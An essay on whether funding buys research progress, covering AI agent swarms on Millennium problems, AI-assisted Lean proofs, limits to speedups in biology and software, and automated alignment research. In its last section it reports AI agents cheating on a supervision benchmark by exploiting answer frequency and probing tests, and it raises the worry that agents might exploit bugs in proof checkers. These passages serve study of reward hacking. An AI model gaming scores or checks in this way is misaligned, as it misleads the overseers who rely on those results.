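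More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). But models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores on Epoch's index in November 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI had a similar experience. Founded in 2023, it installed 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in about four months in 2024, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 model led on several tests. But on 10 November 2026, Musk said the coming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, International Business Times UK, 2026). He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

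The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Meta uses much of its equipment to choose posts and advertisements, and OpenAI rents most of its computers. Companies that are behind may also spend more to catch up. Still, xAI joined the leading group within about two years of starting, which no company could have done on a small budget. Money seems to get a company into that group, but its position there depends more on skill and judgement.

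### A forecast with both limits

A forecaster who is unsure which limit matters can include both. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that developers lack only resources. In that case, they reach the goal in year 10 on present budgets, or in year 5 with extra money. In the other 30 per cent of cases, they also lack an idea, and the chance of finding it is 4 per cent a year on present budgets and 6 per cent with extra money. For simplicity, assume they reach the goal as soon as they find the idea.

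On present budgets, success by year 5 requires finding a missing idea, since resources alone take until year 10. There is a 30 per cent chance that an idea is missing and about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.96^5) of finding it within five years, so the overall chance of success is about 6 per cent. With extra money, success is certain if no idea is missing, which has a 70 per cent chance. If one is missing, the chance of finding it within five years is about 27 per cent (1 − 0.94^5), which adds 8 percentage points, for a total of 78 per cent.

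The table compares this with a sceptic who gives only a 30 per cent chance that resources are the sole limit.

| Chance that only resources are lacking | Budget | By year 5 | By year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | present | 6% | 80% |
| 70% | extra money | 78% | 84% |
| 30% | present | 13% | 53% |
| 30% | extra money | 49% | 62% |

Extra money raises both forecasters' five-year figures a lot, but by year 10 it adds only 4 points for the optimist and 9 for the sceptic. A funder who mainly wants an early result should therefore pay much more than one who can wait. On present budgets, the sceptic is more hopeful than the optimist about year 5, because a new idea could arrive in any year, whereas the resources in this example arrive only in year 10.

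The example treats the two limits as more separate than they are. More compute lets researchers test more ideas, which is why extra money raises the yearly chance from 4 to 6 per cent. The true increase might be much larger if most ideas need large experiments, or close to nothing if most, like the transformer, don't. A new idea may also need years of extra compute before it works, as neural networks did.

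### Evidence that would separate them

A rising score on Epoch's index does less to settle the argument than one might expect, because both sides can explain it. Suppose another year of rapid progress has a 90 per cent chance of happening if only resources are lacking, and a 50 per cent chance if an idea is missing. By Bayes' rule, such a year should raise the optimist's confidence that only resources are lacking from 70 to 81 per cent, and the sceptic's from 30 to 44 per cent, so they would still disagree.

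A better test would keep the method fixed and change only the compute. Researchers could choose tasks that current models fail, train the same kind of model at several sizes, and see whether they fail less often. If the failure rate fell from 80 per cent to 60 and then 45 with each tenfold increase in compute, more money would probably solve the problem. If it stayed at 80 per cent, something other than compute would be missing. An unchanged rate would be weaker evidence than a falling one, however, because some abilities have appeared only once models reached a certain size.

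Researchers could also compare how many examples a model and a person need to learn an unfamiliar skill. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reached the same loss with less text. If the gap with people keeps closing as models grow, more resources could solve the problem Sutskever raises. If it stays wide at every size, he is probably right that a principle is missing.

Finally, they could train a model with a 2023 method and 2026 levels of compute, then compare it with a current model. The difference would show how much recent progress came from new ideas, as the comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher did. But a company would have to spend a large sum on a model it expected to be worse than its own, so a government or charity would probably have to pay.

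## Buying research from machines

A funder who wants more human researchers must wait years for universities to train them or pay extra to hire them away from other work. The owner of a capable AI model can start thousands of copies within hours. The copies need scarce chips and electricity, but they need no training and have no salaries for rival employers to bid up. Until the chips run out, extra spending buys more work.

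AI also makes it much cheaper to change the subject of research. Myers estimates that biomedical scientists want millions of dollars to change topic, but a company can move ten thousand AI agents to a different problem by giving them new instructions, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

### Ten thousand agents

On 1 September, staff at OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. They had begun training a new model four days earlier, and it was already better at mathematics than any of their earlier models. They decided to try it on the institute's six unsolved problems, a few other important ones and some they expected to be easier.

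The model ran as many agents that could write and run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and message other agents in their group. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can reach infinite speed even with no outside force.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluids with friction, so this result made the Navier–Stokes problem look the most promising of the six. OpenAI moved agents from the other five problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It also switched them to a better version of the model when further training produced one. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

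On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof that the equations can break down. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so they sent roughly one message for every 18 pairs. Brooks's worst case, in which everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, would have required far more messages.

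They also wrote about 130 billion tokens. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Anthropic's prices suggest a similar figure. *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, in The Next Web, reports that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for its Fable 5.1 model that autumn, so 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. The $1 million prize would not have covered the computing cost, and OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

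### What the money rested on

Several million dollars covered the cost of running the model but not of training it. No outside buyer could have got the same result for that sum, because OpenAI had not released the model and described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

Another team's experience suggests how much the model mattered. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for about a year with help from earlier models. Scientific American reports that they made slow progress until August 2026, when they proved that a frictionless fluid can break down under a smooth outside force.

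Both teams relied heavily on a method that two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed without AI. Since 2013, most researchers in the field had looked for a breakdown by simulating a fluid on a computer and then proving that the simulation's errors were too small to matter. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral thesis used no computers. He and Córdoba, his supervisor, constructed an infinite series of well-behaved flows and combined them into one that breaks down.

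Their difficulty was keeping the force that pushes the fluid smooth, as the prize required. Each flow in the series needed only a smooth force, but the forces could become rough when added together. By 2023 the two had proved that the Euler equations break down under a rough force. Quanta Magazine describes keeping the combined force smooth as the remaining hurdle, which both AI teams appear to have overcome. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

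OpenAI's millions therefore bought the last step of a proof. Ten years earlier, the same sum would not have bought the model or the method. It could have paid for more mathematicians, but Córdoba says nobody then believed the Navier–Stokes equations could break down, so most of them would probably have been trying to prove the wrong answer.

The rumour, which came from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, also helped by suggesting that the problem was ready to be solved. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had tackled the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI acknowledged that the two had been first to solve their version of the Euler problem and said that neither its staff nor its agents had seen their work before they published it. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Axios's *OpenAI's historic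 math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI tools for unpublished discoveries. A funder that pays to use a company's AI models may be giving its best ideas to a competitor.

### The problems that did not yield

OpenAI reported no results on the other five Millennium problems. The whole effort used about 300 billion tokens, so the other problems, including the easier ones, took about 170 billion. But OpenAI probably moved the agents off the five after only two or three days, so the lack of results is weak evidence about whether they could have solved any. Later that month, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that the company had nearly finished solving a second.

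OpenAI's next release is better evidence, because the company disclosed how many problems it had tried. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, announced an internal model's results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of these results were full solutions and another 27 per cent solved special cases. The full solutions cover about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those attempted. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

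Each result used about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or between $1,700 and $17,000 for each full solution. More than nine in ten problems remained unsolved at that price. Nobody has reported what would happen if 10,000 agents worked on each unsolved problem, so it isn't clear how many need more computing and how many need an idea the model cannot produce.

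### The Riemann hypothesis

One of the problems that OpenAI's agents had left unsolved was solved in November. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, and a standard formula gives 50,849,235, which is 1,701 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the count's upper limit.

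In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution, although Anthropic's Claude had just made progress on a related question. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the work began on 6 October, when OpenAI published an idea that it built on, and ended on 16 November. A week before the announcement, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had expected a proof in about 2035.

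*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how volunteers checked the 17-million-line Lean proof in about a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate programs confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers went through the steps. By comparison, mathematicians took about three years to accept Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

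Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has disclosed what the proof cost. If a line of Lean averages 15 tokens, writing the finished proof once would take about 260 million tokens, or $13,000 at Fable 5.1's list price. The failed attempts and revisions must have cost much more. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) guesses that the proof took at least 1,000 times as much computing as the writer's own mathematical project, which cost $1,300 in subscriptions and extra usage. At the same prices, that guess would put the proof's cost at $1.3 million or more.

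A better-documented case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year, £1 million grant to translate a proof of the theorem into Lean. Anthropic's agents did so in 11 days, but only after an earlier attempt in which they lost track of the project and stopped collaborating.

| Project | Output tokens | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
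| Navier–Stokes proof | 130 billion | 88 hours, plus 17 in Lean | several million dollars |
| One result in the October release | 1 to 20 million | about 3 hours | $100 to $1,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | 6 billion | 11 days | $300,000 at list price |
| Riemann proof | not disclosed | about six weeks | not disclosed |

The Riemann proof also needed a person who could pick a promising approach. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to a setting where a promising pair of ideas might apply, and that Claude far outpaced him after that. A funder with the same computing budget but no such mathematician might have spent it on worse ideas. This kind of guidance may matter less as models improve. For the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's staff chose which problem to concentrate on and passed ideas between groups, but they did not suggest the mathematics in the way Alpöge describes.

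Whether Anthropic's money bought the goal depends on whether the goal was a proof or an understanding of it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute will not pay until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. An unpublished draft in ordinary mathematical prose runs to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at 20 pages every working day would take about 50 years, so mathematicians will have to wait for a shorter version. Alpöge expects one soon, and the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis had a simpler proof within the month.

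Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, doubts that people gain this kind of understanding from being handed an answer. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz reports that Tao compares AI to a machine that lifts weights for people at the gym. A funder who only needs to know whether a statement is true loses nothing when AI supplies the answer, but one who pays for mathematics because the effort leads to new methods might lose a good deal.

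### Where intelligence is not the scarce input

Mathematics suits machine labour unusually well. An agent needs no laboratory to find a proof, and a computer can check each step within minutes or hours. Companies also train models by rewarding right answers, which Metz notes is easier in mathematics than in philosophy or creative writing. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, as expecting the same methods to make AI very good at anything people "can definitely test".

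Many things people want from research are slow or difficult to test. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, listed the obstacles in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much output rises with one more worker or machine, and he wanted to ask the same about intelligence. He named five factors that limit what more of it can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to follow one another.
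- Data may be missing. Particle physicists already have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, clinical trials and their own reluctance to change.
- Physical laws are absolute. No amount of intelligence will send a signal faster than light.

Amodei thinks that powerful AI will eventually get around many of these limits, for example by designing experiments that need less data, or laboratory tests that replace slower ones in animals. He predicted that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, a tenfold speedup that he presents as a guess. His company sells AI, which gives him a reason to be optimistic. Even so, one would expect a much larger speedup if biology lacked only intelligence, because millions of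 expert agents could do much more than ten times the thinking that biologists do now.

### Software and enzymes

In software, a large gain in one step can shrink before it reaches the customer. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

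Amdahl's law is one possible explanation. Suppose writing code takes 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while the rest stays the same. Releases then rise by 30 per cent. Even if the code appeared instantly, they would rise by only 56 per cent, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what went wrong. Programmers may instead be putting more changes into each release, or writing code that nobody needed much.

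The gap between finding something and understanding it is wider in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person works in ten years. But as of early October, nobody knew what the system does, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

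To find out, biologists have to put the genes into living bacteria, expose them to viruses, purify the enzymes and see what they cut. Money can pay for many laboratories to run different tests at once, but the bacteria still need time to grow. Japanese researchers described CRISPR's strange repeated sequences in 1987, but experiments did not show until 2007 that they protect bacteria from viruses. Most of that delay arose because nobody recognised what the sequences might be for. AI agents might have suggested a purpose years earlier, which is the kind of gain Amodei has in mind.

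It is also unclear how much of the discovery the agents made themselves. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, a funder who bought 20,000 agent-hours without a biologist to direct the agents would be less likely to repeat the result.

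### Can AI research speed itself up?

Machine labour might matter most in AI research, where better models could help to build better ones. How far this can go depends on whether research labour can replace the computing power needed for experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two at 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, and at about zero when they counted large experiments.

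To see how the two figures can conflict, suppose computing becomes half as expensive relative to researchers' pay, and companies respond by using six times as much of it per researcher. The elasticity of substitution is then about 2.58, and companies seem very willing to replace one input with the other. But suppose the largest models have also grown sixfold, so that an experiment at that scale takes six times as much computing as before. Each researcher then runs the same number of large experiments, although each one costs three times as much relative to pay. Because the proportions stay fixed when the relative price triples, the elasticity is zero, as if the inputs can't replace each other at all.

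Both calculations can describe the same companies, and which one is right depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the previous decade's improvements in small models. They could account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, whereas an earlier estimate was 22,000-fold. Much of the difference came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the switch to transformers. A researcher who tested the transformer at only one small size would have badly underestimated its benefit.

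That supports the lower estimate, though not one as low as zero. Gundlach and colleagues found the pattern by training small models of several sizes and extending the trend. Enough skilled labour could do the same for new ideas, but a trend from small models can mislead, as Kaplan's first scaling law did.

Estimates based on human researchers also leave out the fact that AI agents and their experiments compete for the same chips. Suppose thinking and experiments each use half of a laboratory's computing, and the laboratory needs both in fixed proportions. If better software cut the computing needed for thinking to zero, the laboratory could at most double its experiments. If experiments took 90 per cent of the computing, the same change would allow only 11 per cent more. The gain could be larger if the agents found ways to learn the same thing from experiments that use less computing, and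 the two sides disagree mainly about this possibility.

### Paying for AI safety research

AI safety research aims to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people supervising them. Few people have the skills for it, so machines could relieve a shortage of researchers. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that aimed to build an automated safety researcher. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

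Wentworth doubts that anyone can buy alignment research from machines. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) argues that buyers who can't judge human experts will have the same trouble with AI. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) argues that "slop" is a greater danger than deliberate sabotage by an AI. Slop is research that looks sound to the people who ordered it but fails once they rely on it to build something much more powerful. Spending more would produce more slop, and buyers might not notice the mistake until it was too late to correct.

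Jan Leike, who later helped lead OpenAI's disbanded team, argued the opposite in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He thought judging research was easier than doing it, so people could check work they would never have produced themselves. A proof in Lean is clearly easier to check than to write. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates experiments, which other researchers can repeat, from conceptual arguments about how future systems might behave, which researchers can mostly only debate. He hopes that machines can do the experiments first and that the results will help people judge the arguments.

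Anthropic tried part of this in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). It asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The agents' score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that they closed. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in another five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

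Some of the agents also cheated. The most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so one agent ignored the weak model and told the strong one to pick that answer. Another ran pieces of code against tests to find out which were correct. Anthropic's staff caught and discounted these tricks, but this depended on knowing what an honest solution looked like. The best honest method closed 94 per cent of the gap on new mathematics problems and 47 per cent on new coding problems. When Anthropic tried the method on a full-size model with its normal training system, it found no significant improvement.

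This is good evidence for both sides. Agents raised a score quickly and cheaply, which is what Leike's plan needs, but the score was a poor guide to what Anthropic wanted, as Wentworth would expect. The staff discovered this within weeks because they had a larger model to test the method on. Nobody can yet run the equivalent test for a system much more capable than any that exists.

Once machines began to produce proofs in Lean, even the software that checks them needed strengthening. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, and that several bugs turned up in the small program that decides whether a Lean proof is valid. People worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner had not seen one do so unless somebody had asked it to. Programmers responded by writing more independent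 checkers. Breitner finished one in time for the Riemann proof, and it comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

Safety researchers can't copy this solution directly, because it depends on an exact statement of what the checker should accept. Mathematicians could state the Riemann hypothesis in Lean without having a proof. Nobody has written a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to be honest with its developers in every situation. A funder can still buy useful work on narrower questions, such as whether a monitor detects when a model cheats on a known set of tasks. The funder should keep some of the tests hidden from the agents and spend part of the budget on people who try to break the results.
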